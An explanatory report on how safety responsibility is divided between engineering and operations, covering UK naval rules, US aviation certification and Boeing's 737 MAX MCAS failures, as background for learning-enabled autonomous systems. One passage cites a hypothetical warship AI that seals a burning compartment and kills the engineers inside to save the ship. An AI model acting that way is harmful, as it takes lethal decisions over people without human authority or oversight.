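# Assigning responsibility for learning-enabled autonomous systems across engineering and operations

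## What does it mean to divide safety between engineering and operations?

Cars, ships, aircraft and weapons can kill people in two broad ways: the machine can fail, or somebody can misuse a machine that works. Most industries give these problems to separate organisations. Engineers, and the bodies that check their work, are responsible for the machine. The organisation that operates the machine is responsible for selecting, training and supervising the people who use it. Aviation has an especially elaborate version of this division, with one set of approvals for the aircraft and another for airlines and their crews, but simpler versions exist for many dangerous machines.

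Machine learning complicates the division between engineering and operations. A learning-enabled system has at least one function that comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer, such as a car that recognises pedestrians with a neural network. These systems can make decisions that a trained person used to make, so it is unclear whether engineering or operations should check those decisions.

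### The two claims

British defence calls the engineering half "safe to operate", the claim that the equipment is safe when people use it within its stated limits. It calls the operational half "operate safely", the claim that competent people will use it within those limits.

In *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, a paper on how the Royal Navy might gain confidence in autonomous systems, Spayne, Lacey and colleagues point out that road safety in Britain is divided the same way. A car has to meet design standards and pass a roadworthiness test, the MOT, while its driver has to pass an examination and hold a licence. The car and the driver are assessed independently. The group's journal article *Operating itself safely* (2025) uses a handgun as its example. Design, calibration and maintenance certificates show that the weapon is safe to operate, while training makes the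 soldier competent to judge how and when to pull the trigger.

The engineering claim is that the risk is acceptable if people use the weapon within its limits. The certificate doesn't cover a soldier who points it at a friend. The operational claim is that people will stay within those limits. Either claim isn't worth much without the other, just as road safety depends on both working brakes and a sober, licensed driver.

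The Defence Maritime Regulator's *DSA03 DMR Regulatory Terms and Definitions* (2025), the official glossary for British naval shipping, formally defines both "safe to operate" and "operate safely". Safe to operate is a declaration about a vessel inside its "operating envelope", the calculated limits within which risks are as low as reasonably practicable. Operate safely requires more than a qualified operator. A named senior person has to conclude that an activity is safe in its particular context, considering training, equipment, staffing, information and logistics together. A vessel that was safe to operate last month probably still is, but whether it can be operated safely may change with the crew or the task.

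Engineering sets limits on how a system can be used, and operations normally has to stay within them. Before a ship can go to sea, its commanding officer must receive a summary of the main restrictions that its design and certificates impose. Under the Defence Maritime Regulator's *DMR Regulation Compliance Matrix* (2025), the ship's activity must then stay within these limits, or envelope, unless exceptional circumstances require the ship to carry out a defence task. For learning-enabled systems, the corresponding term is operational design domain, which means the stated conditions under which the developer intends the system to work, such as motorways in daylight and dry weather.

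Technical certification is a formal finding, based on engineering evidence, that equipment meets its safety requirements. Under the regulator's definition, an independent body makes this finding. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. It breaks one overall claim into narrower claims and supports them with test results and calculations. The argument holds only for the use and environment that its writers considered. Human oversight belongs to the operational side. Whoever runs the operation arranges for trained people to supervise the system while it is in use, with the ability to intervene.

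### Why the division works for ordinary machines

Engineers can certify an ordinary machine in advance because they know fairly precisely what it will do. *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual process. The engineers draw a boundary around the system and list its functions and its connections to other systems. They look for ways it could behave dangerously and classify the risks. They then add safety functions, built to a stricter standard where the risk is higher, and test the result against the requirements.

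Factories build many copies of an aircraft or car, so the authority approves the type instead of repeating the whole assessment for each copy. If the first example passes and the manufacturing process is sound, later copies should behave in the same way. This depends on the machine being deterministic and predictable. Porter and colleagues describe the engineer as controlling both the "what" (what the system can do) and the "how" (how it gets from an input to an action). That control has gaps even for conventional machines, because engineers can fail to imagine a hazard or misunderstand where the boundary lies. But as long as the behaviour is understandable in principle, it is reasonable to make someone responsible for understanding it.

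Judgement stays with people, and checking people takes other methods. A driving test samples only a few of the situations a driver will meet, but it is acceptable evidence partly because examiners know roughly how people carry a skill from one situation to the next. A candidate who stops for a pedestrian in a red coat, for example, will almost certainly stop for one in a blue coat. People are nevertheless less predictable than valves, which is partly why operations adds rules, supervision and discipline to the examination.

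Each side can therefore have its own specialists, who do not need the other side's expertise. In the Royal Navy, as Spayne and colleagues describe it, the authorities for ships and equipment defend the safety case and obtain certification from a separate body, the Naval Authority. Training authorities make sure personnel are competent. The commanding officer then brings the people and machines together as a single team.

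### Automated and autonomous machines, and the people around them

The division also works well for automation that follows written rules. Spayne and colleagues explain this with fire alarms. An automatic alarm rings a bell when smoke reaches a detector. An automated alarm combines several sensors using logic an engineer defined beforehand. Heat without smoke produces a warning to investigate, smoke without heat sounds the alarm, and heat and smoke together set off the alarm and a spray. An engineer can print these rules as a table and check every row.

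Their autonomous example is an AI that manages a warship's machinery and was trained on millions of human examples. It detects a fire near a leaking fuel valve, takes account of where the crew are and what the ship is doing, and estimates that the engineers in the compartment can neither put out the fire nor escape before it spreads. It seals the compartment with them inside and removes the oxygen. The engineers die and the ship survives. The system did not look up that decision in a table, and it might have chosen differently if its inputs had been slightly different. Most of the twenty people from defence and industry whom Spayne and colleagues interviewed confused automated systems with autonomous ones.

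Official definitions of autonomy do not help much. *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, Enemark's submission to Parliament, quotes a strict definition used by the UK government, under which an autonomous system must understand "higher-level intent and direction" and decide on a course of action without depending on human oversight. Enemark thought that only some highly sophisticated future AI would qualify. The Defence Maritime Regulator requires only that a vessel can operate without human intervention in one or more functions for all or part of a voyage, which a fairly simple autopilot might manage. In what follows, an automated system carries out rules that somebody wrote, and an autonomous system chooses its own action in situations for which nobody wrote a rule.

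"Learning-enabled" describes how developers made a system, and "autonomous" describes how much they let it do on its own. A trained pedestrian detector that only sounds a buzzer is learning-enabled but hardly autonomous. Safety is harder to ensure when a system is both.

A learning-enabled autonomous system usually involves three parties. The developer is the organisation that designs, trains and builds the system. The operator is the organisation that runs it in service. The supervisor is the individual pilot, driver or controller who watches it and may intervene. For a driverless taxi, the developer might be a software company, the operator a taxi firm, and the supervisor a person in a control room. One company can be both developer and operator. In this report, "operator" always means the organisation, although in everyday English and much of the technical literature it means the person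 at the controls.

### Four senses of "responsible"

Arguments about who is responsible for a machine often go wrong because people use "responsible" in different senses. In 1968, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished several of these senses with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Deborah Johnson quotes in the encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety because of his post, and for the loss of the ship because his drinking caused it. The courts held him legally responsible, and he was also morally responsible for the deaths.

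Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, adapt Hart's scheme to learning-enabled systems. Role responsibility is a duty that comes with a post or function, assigned before anything goes wrong. Causal responsibility means having been a cause of an event, though not necessarily the only cause or the main one. It need not involve blame: in an example of Johnson's, a driver who has a heart attack and runs a stop sign has caused the crash without being at fault. Legal liability is exposure to punishment or to a claim for compensation. This too can exist without fault, as when a company has to pay for a defect that it did everything possible to prevent. Moral responsibility, in the sense that invites blame, has stricter conditions. The person must have been a cause, must have had a practical choice, must have been able to foresee the consequences, and must have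 fallen short of a duty or of the care that people owe one another. (Hart's own fourth category was the mental capacity to answer for one's actions, which Porter and colleagues take for granted.)

In Hart's story, all four senses of responsibility apply to one man. In complex operations they more typically apply to different parties, as they did in the loss of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*. The ship left Zeebrugge in Belgium on 6 March 1987 with its bow doors open, flooded and capsized. The official summary, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, gives the death toll as 193.

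Role responsibility for closing the doors clearly belonged to the assistant bosun, a member of the deck crew, who was asleep in his cabin. Causal responsibility spread wider, because the open doors could sink the ferry only if it put to sea and nobody stopped it. According to the captain's lawyer, the captain had relied on procedures for checking the doors that had proved safe on 60,000 crossings. An official inquiry criticised the company's procedures.

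Nobody was held criminally liable. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Manslaughter Trial in ’87 British Ferry Disaster Collapses* that the case against the shipping company and seven individuals ended after 27 days in court. The prosecution had alleged an "obvious" risk that the ship would sail with its doors open, but the judge found that "It was not obvious to any of these people until it happened to them." The judge ruled the evidence insufficient against the company and five of the individuals, and the prosecution dropped the charges against the other two. Moral responsibility is still open to argument, because it depends on whether people could reasonably have foreseen the danger, even if nobody did.

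Role responsibility is the main concern from here on, because it is the sense of responsibility that organisations can settle before anybody is hurt. According to Karin Boxer's chapter in Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*, Hart's best guess was that we reserve the word "responsibilities" for fairly complex or extensive duties that need attention over a long period, and not for an order to pick up one piece of litter. Hart also allowed informal roles, so if two friends on a mountaineering trip agree that one will look after the food and the other the maps, each has a role responsibility.

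A responsibility can still be assigned badly. Porter and colleagues propose that a role responsibility should be clearly stated, suited to its context, achievable with the holder's abilities and support, and free of conflict with the holder's other duties. A person cannot achieve an instantaneous takeover of a self-driving car, even if the manual requires it. A safety duty is unassigned if no person or organisation has accepted it or if its holder lacks the means to carry it out, even when an organisation chart names someone for it.

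### Authority, responsibility and accountability

Authority is the power to decide, for instance to approve a change to a ship's doors or to cancel a sailing. Responsibility, in the role sense, is the obligation to do something, such as inspecting the doors. Accountability is the obligation to answer for an outcome, such as whether the doors stay shut, even when another person or a machine performed the action. (Philosophers sometimes use "accountability" more narrowly, for deserving blame.) UK defence assigns accountability to a duty holder, a named senior person who answers personally for the risk to life from an activity. It is often sensible for different people to hold authority, responsibility and accountability, but an engineer who has to make a sensor reliable is poorly placed to do so without the power to delay its delivery.

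When a machine takes over a task from a person, any duty that went with the task has to go to another person or to an organisation. No legal system treats AI systems as persons, so they cannot hold legal duties. Porter and colleagues argue that AI systems cannot hold moral duties either, because they cannot choose to act differently.

### When a trained component takes over judgement

Neither set of specialists is well equipped to take on that duty. Engineers need a description of correct behaviour to test against, but developers use machine learning largely where, as Porter and colleagues observed in 2018, the relationship between inputs and outputs is difficult or impossible to write down. Spayne and colleagues conclude that equipment authorities cannot assess such components with the usual software certification. Driving examiners and military instructors know how to assess judgement,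 but only in human beings. Checking a trained model involves checking the data behind it, which is a job for data scientists and beyond what training authorities can do. In the Royal Navy analysis, the two claims, once separate, begin to overlap. If software inside the handgun decides when to fire, neither the weapon's design certificate nor the soldier's training is evidence that the software will choose the right moment.

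## How does aviation divide responsibility for a safe flight?

An airline flight depends on work that several organisations do at different times. One company designed the aircraft, perhaps decades ago, and a factory built it. An airline operates it, mechanics inspect it between flights, and two pilots fly it while a series of air traffic controllers direct it. Aviation law gives each of them separate duties. The rules below are mostly those of the United States, where the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is the regulator. European rules divide the duties in much the same way.

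The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) summarizes the division of responsibility. The manufacturer is responsible for designing and producing systems that perform their intended function. The pilot is responsible for conducting a specific flight safely, given the aircraft and the conditions on the day. The airline has to support the pilot before and during the flight.

### From the design to the departure gate

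The company that designs an airliner applies for a type certificate, which is the regulator's approval of the design. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 21—Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, the company must show that the design meets every applicable requirement and sign a statement that it has complied (section 21.20). The FAA must then find for itself that the design complies and that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe for its category (section 21.21). If existing standards don't cover an unusual design feature, the FAA writes special conditions intended to provide equivalent safety. A type certificate normally has no expiry date, and its holder has several duties for as long as it holds the certificate, including reporting defects.

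The manufacturer is often the same company, but it needs a separate production certificate. It must run a quality system and ensure that each aircraft matches the approved design and is in a condition for safe operation (sections 21.137 and 21.146). It must also name an accountable manager with authority over all production under the certificate (section 21.135). If the factory fits a part badly, the FAA can then go to someone with the power to change how the factory works.

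Section 121.535 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) makes an airline responsible for "operational control" of its international flights, which means authority over starting, conducting and ending them. Under section 121.363, the airline also has primary responsibility for keeping its aircraft airworthy, even when it pays another company to do the maintenance.

A NASA paper on accountability for automated aircraft, *The Viability of Digital Flight, Part 1* (Lacher, Wing and colleagues, 2025), uses maintenance to show how these duties fit together. The mechanic is accountable for doing the work to the required standard. The pilot is accountable for making sure that a licensed mechanic has signed the logbook, but does not inspect the work. At a large airline, the flight dispatcher must also check that no required maintenance is overdue. The airline is accountable for hiring and training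 qualified staff, and the regulator for a licensing process that keeps out incompetent people. An outside repair company is accountable to both the airline that hired it and the regulator. Each person relies on the previous one being competent, and the main evidence of that competence is the licence.

Section 91.7 of the operating rules in the US Code of Federal Regulations requires the pilot in command (the captain, on an airliner) to determine before departure whether the aircraft is in a condition for safe flight. In the air, the controller is accountable for issuing clearances that keep aircraft safely apart, and the pilot is accountable for following them. Other people set the separation standard that the controller applies. Lacher and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that runs into dangerous turbulence from the one ahead. A proper review would cover whether the standard was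 right, as well as whether the controller applied it.

The regulator has to answer to somebody too, and in the United States that is Congress. After the ValuJet crash in 1996, Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote the aviation industry, which seemed to conflict with its duty to regulate safety. After the Colgan Air crash in 2009, it made the FAA require more experience of airline pilots. (The FAA also runs most American air traffic control, so on a typical flight it employs some of the people whose work it regulates.)

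Lacher and colleagues object to describing these arrangements as shared accountability. They argue that if two parties seem to share accountability for a function, nobody has broken it into small enough pieces, which can lead to confusion, a gap in the safety checks, or a scapegoat. For example, keeping the aircraft airworthy sounds like a shared duty, but it includes smaller tasks that clearly belong to someone, such as checking the logbook for a signature.

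### How safe does the equipment have to be?

Section 25.1309 is the main US requirement for an airliner's systems, as distinct from its structural strength or handling. The FAA revised it in a final rule in August 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). The requirement sets its limits in words, such as "extremely improbable". The FAA's guidance document, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), gives the corresponding numbers, though a manufacturer may propose another method of showing compliance.

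The limits apply to "failure conditions". A failure condition is a harmful effect on the aircraft or on people, together with the faults that could produce it. The worse the effect, the rarer it has to be:

| Class | Typical effects | Limit in words | Approximate limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | None |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | Probable | 1 in 1,000 |
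| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possible injuries | Remote | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to be reliable, or a few serious or fatal injuries | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 1 in 1 billion |

Manufacturers do not have to calculate a probability for minor failures. Catastrophic failures must be "extremely improbable", which means nobody expects one to happen even once in the working lives of all aircraft of that type.

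The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to Concorde, the supersonic airliner. In the 1960s, British regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused roughly 10% of them. They reasoned that Concorde's systems should do better than that, so they should cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million hours. Adding up the probability of every hazard on an aircraft turned out to be impractical. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

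10⁻⁶ (severe accidents per hour) × 0.1 (share due to systems) ÷ 100 (failure conditions) = 10⁻⁹

The limit applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately. People sometimes quote it as the permitted crash rate of a whole aircraft, which would be a much stricter standard. A fleet of 1,000 airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years would fly 90 million hours. One failure condition exactly at the limit would have about a 9% chance of occurring in that fleet. If 100 conditions were all at the limit, the fleet would suffer about nine catastrophes. That would be an alarming record for a modern airliner, so safety depends on most conditions being much rarer than the limit, as they presumably are.

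The FAA says that the figures are not accident-rate goals. Meeting them is also not enough if experience suggests that the failure can happen. The agency has kept the Concorde figures because, combined with engineering judgement and "fail-safe" design, they have produced acceptable safety in service. Fail-safe design assumes that any single part may fail on any flight, however reliable it is. No single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophe, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the need for a backup by showing that the main part almost never breaks.

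### How a safety assessment allocates the target

Engineers start a system safety assessment by listing functions, before they have settled the details of the design. For each function, they ask what would happen if it stopped or went wrong. An airspeed display, for instance, might go blank, which the pilots would notice, or show a believable but false speed, which they might not. These are different failure conditions and may belong in different classes. The class sets the maximum allowed probability of each failure condition and how thorough the analysis has to be.

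The engineers then work down from each serious failure condition to the parts that could cause it, often using a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that would lead to that condition. They also work upwards, considering the effects of failure one part at a time. They use the parts' failure rates to calculate whether the whole design meets its target.

Suppose a catastrophe requires a part to fail in flight after its backup has already failed unnoticed. If the chance that the backup has failed is 1 in 1,000, the main part can fail about once in a million hours, which keeps the combined rate to about one in a billion hours (10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹). If the main part fails ten times as often, the chance of a failed backup has to drop to 1 in 10,000. Under FAA guidance, the chance of a hidden failure of this kind should generally be 1 in 1,000 or better. That chance depends on the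 backup's failure rate and the time between checks, so a backup that fails once in 100,000 hours would need a check every 100 hours to meet the 1 in 1,000 limit.

Multiplying the failure probabilities of a part and its backup is valid only if the two failures are independent. A fluid leak, a fire, a lost power supply or a faulty shared sensor can disable both parts at once. Engineers therefore have to look for common causes, including ones unrelated to how the parts work, such as two sets of wires running through the same compartment. If a manufacturer cannot show that a set of failures is independent, the FAA treats the set as a single failure, which must not be able to cause a catastrophe.

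Failure rates are much less useful for design mistakes, because a wrong line of software is there from the first flight, whereas a valve wears out at a measurable rate. In simple systems, engineers can find design mistakes by testing everything the system can do. Complex systems have too many possible states for that, so the FAA accepts "development assurance", which consists of planned checks that the requirements are right and that the design and the finished product meet them. The checks are more rigorous when the possible consequences are more serious. They give grounds for confidence in the software, but they don't measure the probability that it is wrong.

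The calculation also contains no error rate for pilots or mechanics, because the FAA does not consider it feasible to estimate one. Manufacturers must consider human error, but they do so through judgement and testing. Much of the operational side is therefore assessed by other methods and is not covered by the one-in-a-billion figure.

### What makes the operation safe?

An airline needs its own certificate from the regulator before it can carry passengers, even if its aircraft are already certified. It also has to write down who does what in its operations specifications, which the regulator approves. Its pilots need licences and, to fly an airliner, a type rating, which is a qualification for that particular type of aircraft. Even an experienced airline pilot has to train and pass a test before taking command of a substantially different type. Airlines also train pilots in their own procedures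 and routes, and pilots have to keep passing checks throughout their careers.

Training and licences mostly concern individuals. To deal with organisational problems, airlines must also run a safety management system (SMS), a formal process for finding risks, reducing them and checking that the reduction worked. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, has made SMS an international standard. An SMS has four components: safety policy, risk management, assurance and promotion.

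Suppose several crews report nearly turning onto the wrong taxiway at the same airport. Under the safety policy, a specific manager should already be responsible for dealing with this. Risk management means working out how serious the problem is and perhaps changing the crews' briefing. Assurance means checking later reports to see whether the change worked, and promotion means telling other crews and encouraging them to keep reporting. An airline without such a system might retrain the last crew that made the mistake and leave the confusing briefing unchanged.

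In April 2024, the FAA extended its safety management system (SMS) requirement beyond operators to most holders of production certificates and to type-certificate holders who license others to build their designs. Aircraft manufacturers and airlines must now manage safety in broadly similar ways, although they are still responsible for different things.

During the flight, the pilot in command has a heavy responsibility, but also the authority to match. Section 91.3 of the Code of Federal Regulations makes the pilot "directly responsible for" the operation of the aircraft and the "final authority" over it. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break any of the general operating rules as far as the emergency requires, but must send the FAA a written report if it asks for one. Under the airline rules, the pilot is also responsible for the safety of the passengers, crew,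 cargo and aircraft.

In practice, aviation makes the pilot responsible for situations nobody planned for. The FAA acknowledges that aircraft occasionally meet conditions outside the boundaries that designers and airlines had in mind, and says that "the pilot must manage these situations with the capabilities available to them." Giving pilots this responsibility is reasonable as long as they can understand what is happening and respond. The FAA warns in the same document that if automation performs a task and the pilot cannot take over, managing unforeseen situations becomes difficult or impossible.

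### What connects engineering and operations?

The flight manual is the most direct link between the engineers and the crew. Section 21.5 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires the type-certificate holder to provide an approved manual with each new aircraft, which contains operating limitations such as the aircraft's maximum weight and speed. Section 91.9 forbids anyone to fly the aircraft without complying with those limitations. So the crew must legally stay within the conditions under which the engineers claimed the aircraft was safe.

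Safety calculations can create duties for mechanics in a similar way. If a calculation assumes that a hidden backup is checked every 100 hours, that check can become a "certification maintenance requirement". It then goes into the mandatory part of the maintenance instructions, and the airline must ensure it is done. If the airline skipped the check, the probability the engineers calculated would no longer be correct, even though nobody had changed the aircraft.

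Some designs are safe only if the crew notices a failure and responds correctly. The FAA expects the manufacturer to verify that the aircraft gives the warning, that pilots will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to finish the necessary action in time. Pilots and specialists in human performance review these assumptions, and complicated cases may need tests in a simulator or in flight. If the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the manufacturer can treat the crew's response as successful in the safety analysis, in effect giving it a success rate of 100%.

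Assumptions about how pilots will respond can greatly change how reliable a system has to be. Suppose a failure would destroy the aircraft if the pilots did nothing, but the manufacturer expects them to intervene and so classes it as hazardous rather than catastrophic. The limit on its probability is then 1 in 10 million per flight hour instead of 1 in a billion. If real crews are too slow or too confused to intervene, the manufacturer may have designed the system to a standard 100 times too lax. The FAA tells manufacturers to consider what happens if pilots respond late or not at all, and not to use crew action as a substitute for proper design. It also asks for clearer records of assumed pilot response times, as Congress instructed when it changed the certification law after the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

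European regulators further connect design and operations through operational suitability data. A manufacturer applying for a type certificate must also propose the minimum training pilots need for that type of aircraft, the data for building a realistic simulator, a list of equipment that may be out of order at departure, and material for cabin crew and mechanics. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency approves the data as part of the type certificate, and airlines and training schools then base their own programmes on it. American regulators also evaluate training needs, but they do so through a separate board and don't include the result in the type certificate. The European arrangement seems tidier to the extent that it makes the designer state, before the aircraft enters service, what pilots will need to know.

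Information also has to travel back from operations to engineering. A type-certificate holder must report certain failures, malfunctions and defects to the FAA within 24 hours of determining that they have occurred (section 21.3). These include fires, engine failures and flight-control problems that interfere with normal control of the aircraft. One weakness of the rule is that the company itself determines whether its product caused the event, and it need not report failures that it attributes to improper maintenance or use.

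For twin-engine airliners that fly long distances from the nearest airport, the Code of Federal Regulations goes further and ties the design approval to measured performance. This is closer to continuous monitoring than most product approvals are. The companies that hold the aircraft and engine certificates must report regularly on the reliability of the worldwide fleet. They must also issue guidance to help airlines keep in-flight engine shutdowns below a limit of 0.02 per 1,000 engine hours for aircraft approved to fly up to 180 minutes from an airport, and 0.01 for those approved to fly farther.

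If the FAA finds that an aircraft type has an unsafe condition, it can issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect or repair every affected aircraft or to operate it differently. If fixing the condition requires a design change, the type-certificate holder must submit one at the FAA's request and make the details available to all operators (section 21.99). Operators must then comply with the directive or stop flying the aircraft.

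### Explicit and implicit accountability

Lacher and colleagues distinguish two forms of accountability in aviation. Explicit accountability is clear and well documented, usually in a law, regulation or formal agreement, and gives one party the authority to hold another to account. For example, an airline is explicitly accountable to the regulator. Implicit accountability comes from training, common practice or an understanding between colleagues, and doesn't clearly give anyone that authority.

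Pilots flying by sight near a small airfield without a control tower are implicitly accountable to one another. They are supposed to join the usual traffic pattern and announce their intentions, and a pilot who doesn't makes everyone else compensate. A controller is implicitly accountable to pilots for not giving them needlessly burdensome instructions. An equipment developer is explicitly accountable to the regulator that certifies the equipment but, in the NASA paper's scheme, only implicitly accountable to the airline for how well the equipment performs.

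Several well-known accidents happened after nobody in the cockpit challenged a captain's bad decision. The captain was explicitly accountable for the flight, but any crew member who knew about the danger and kept quiet had also missed a chance to prevent the accident. Airlines responded with crew resource management, training in how to share information and speak up. According to Lacher and colleagues, this training made clear that the other crew members were implicitly accountable too.

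Not all of these understandings are written into rules. Lacher and colleagues argue that the aviation community tolerates some ambiguity because it trusts that, after an incident, investigators can usually work out which human decisions went wrong and organisations will make corrections. They attribute this trust to SMS and to "just culture", a policy of encouraging people to report errors and hazards by using the reports mainly to learn rather than to punish.

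Just culture has some legal backing. American pilots, controllers and others can send safety reports to NASA, which does not regulate them. Section 91.25 of the Code of Federal Regulations bars the FAA from using those reports, or information from them, in enforcement action, except for information about accidents or crimes. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude can therefore report that an instruction was confusing without the FAA using the report against them. The FAA can still act on evidence it gets elsewhere.

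The argument about trust is plausible, but it is a judgement by five aviation specialists, who also drew on workshops with people from industry, universities and NASA. They did not measure how much ambiguity people in aviation accept, or compare aviation with an industry that has weaker investigations. It is also unclear how far the tolerance extends to machines. The paper's summary says that some ambiguity will probably remain acceptable as systems become more autonomous. Elsewhere the paper says that the kind of ambiguity people accept in human decisions will probably stop being acceptable once automated systems make those decisions, partly because Americans seem less forgiving of technology than of people. The two statements are compatible if "some" means fairly little. In any case, the paper says that any operator that uses automation to keep aircraft apart should be explicitly accountable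 to the regulator for it.

### What do other sectors lack?

Other industries have copied parts of this system. Lacher and colleagues mention that health care, nuclear energy and railways have modeled their safety culture on aviation's. Few industries have the whole system, though, and some of the missing parts matter to anyone who wants to use aviation as a template for learning-enabled systems.

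In aviation, the designer, factory, airline, repair company, mechanic, dispatcher and pilot all need some form of approval from the regulator, which can usually revoke it. In most other industries, the regulator deals with only one or two of the equivalent parties and leaves the rest to contracts or the courts. A company that supplies a trained component to a manufacturer may have no direct relationship with a safety regulator.

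Aircraft designers also know a lot about who will use their aircraft. An airline pilot has trained on the type, and the flight manual legally limits what the pilot can do with it. In Britain, by contrast, an ordinary driving licence covers a huge variety of cars, and a driver can buy an unfamiliar one and take it straight onto a motorway. It is therefore much more reasonable for an aircraft designer than for a car designer to assume that the user will respond in a particular way.

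Airliners are few, expensive and easy to trace, so a regulator can find every copy of a faulty design and ground it. Their operators are professional organisations that keep records and employ staff to read safety notices. Private owners of consumer products are much harder to reach and may ignore the notices they receive.

A sector could adopt most of these features by changing its laws and spending enough money, but aviation's record would be harder to copy. The Concorde figures are based on decades of service. A new kind of machine has no such history, so its regulator would have to trust the method before having much evidence that it worked.

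## How did the division fail before machine learning?

Aviation has also had accidents in which several organisations were supposed to control a danger and none did. Well-documented examples are the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019 and the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006. Machine learning played no part in any of them. In each case, the claim that the aircraft was safe depended on work or behaviour that one organisation expected of another, which either didn't know about the expectation or didn't meet it.

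### What the 737 MAX software did

The 737 MAX updated an airliner first certified in 1967. Its larger engines tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If that angle gets too high, the wing stalls and loses lift. To counter this tendency, Boeing added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

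*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the simple logic of MCAS. The system worked only when the autopilot was off and the wing flaps were fully retracted. If an angle-of-attack sensor gave a reading above a set threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading was still too high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

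MCAS contained no machine learning, and an engineer could have read every rule in it. It took its settings from a lookup table, and Boeing added values for low speeds to that table during flight testing, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), an assessment by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta with its left sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than its right one. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered each push until the last few, which they only partly corrected. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

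On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 read about 59 degrees higher than the right. This crew apparently did switch off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser, as Boeing's procedure required. But the stabiliser was already so far out of position that the pilots had to keep pulling on the controls to stay level. The flight data suggest they had turned the motor back on by about 30 seconds before impact. MCAS then activated again, and all 157 people on board died.

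### The four-second assumption

Boeing had assessed the risk of MCAS moving the stabiliser when it shouldn't. For normal flight, it classed this failure as "major", which allows a probability of about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour. The classification depended on how pilots would respond. Boeing told the NTSB it had assumed they would readily recognise the problem, act immediately to relieve the forces on the controls, and follow a memorised procedure if the movement continued.

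According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing allowed pilots one second to recognise the failure and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabiliser would move 1.08 degrees in those four seconds, which the pilots should have been able to overcome. On the Lion Air flight, the first movement lasted 10 seconds.

The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test flights. Test pilots know which failure is coming, so under the guidance they must wait, often for three seconds after recognising it, before responding. Versions of this rule go back to at least 1968. Manufacturers seem to have used it to predict how quickly airline pilots would respond. The reviewers found no studies that supported the figures and several with evidence against them, including a NASA study in which working airline pilots took substantially longer even when they expected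 the event. Yet the FAA asked manufacturers to justify their assumed recognition time only if it was shorter than one second.

Boeing tested the failure with pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser directly, without simulating the faulty sensor that might cause the movement. On the real flights, the sensor fault also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The airline pilots therefore had to deal with several alarms and more than one possible checklist, not the single problem given to the simulator pilots. Boeing explained that the tests concerned the response to MCAS, regardless of the cause.

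A different crew had flown the Lion Air aircraft with the same fault on its previous flight. They landed safely, but only after several nose-down movements and turning the stabiliser motor off, on and off again. Even these pilots didn't respond as Boeing had assumed. Boeing had also concluded that repeated activations were no worse than a single one, because it expected the crew to put the stabiliser back each time.

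Boeing also classed the MCAS failure as hazardous in some less common flight conditions, with a probability limit of 1 in 10 million. It met this limit partly by counting a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in those conditions, so the failure itself could be as likely as 1 in 10,000 (10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷). The reviewers thought the 1 in 1,000 figure was meant for choosing which flight tests to run, not for this calculation.

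### Who should have checked it?

The FAA was responsible for checking that the MAX met the rules, but it delegated much of this work to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf, a common practice around the world. The Boeing unit that did this work had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45, 24 of them engineers. The FAA initially kept the review of MCAS-related safety documents for itself but later delegated that too.

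The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing's descriptions of MCAS were scattered among so many documents that FAA specialists would not have learned key details from them, such as how far the function could move the stabiliser. When Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, its pilots reassessed the hazard in a simulator and kept the same classification, but the company did not update the formal safety assessment.

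A separate FAA group, the Flight Standardization Board, evaluated what training pilots would need. It received so little information about MCAS that, in the reviewers' judgement, it would not have known anything was missing. The draft operating manual for crews originally described MCAS, but Boeing removed the description in early 2016, around the time it extended the function. Boeing had no formal process for getting agreement from training or operations specialists.

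Airlines could not train pilots to deal with MCAS, because neither they nor the pilots had been told about it. Boeing also assumed that MAX pilots would have flown the previous 737, but the first officer of the Ethiopian flight had gone straight to the MAX. No airline had agreed to provide crews who would correct an MCAS failure within four seconds, and probably none could honestly have done so.

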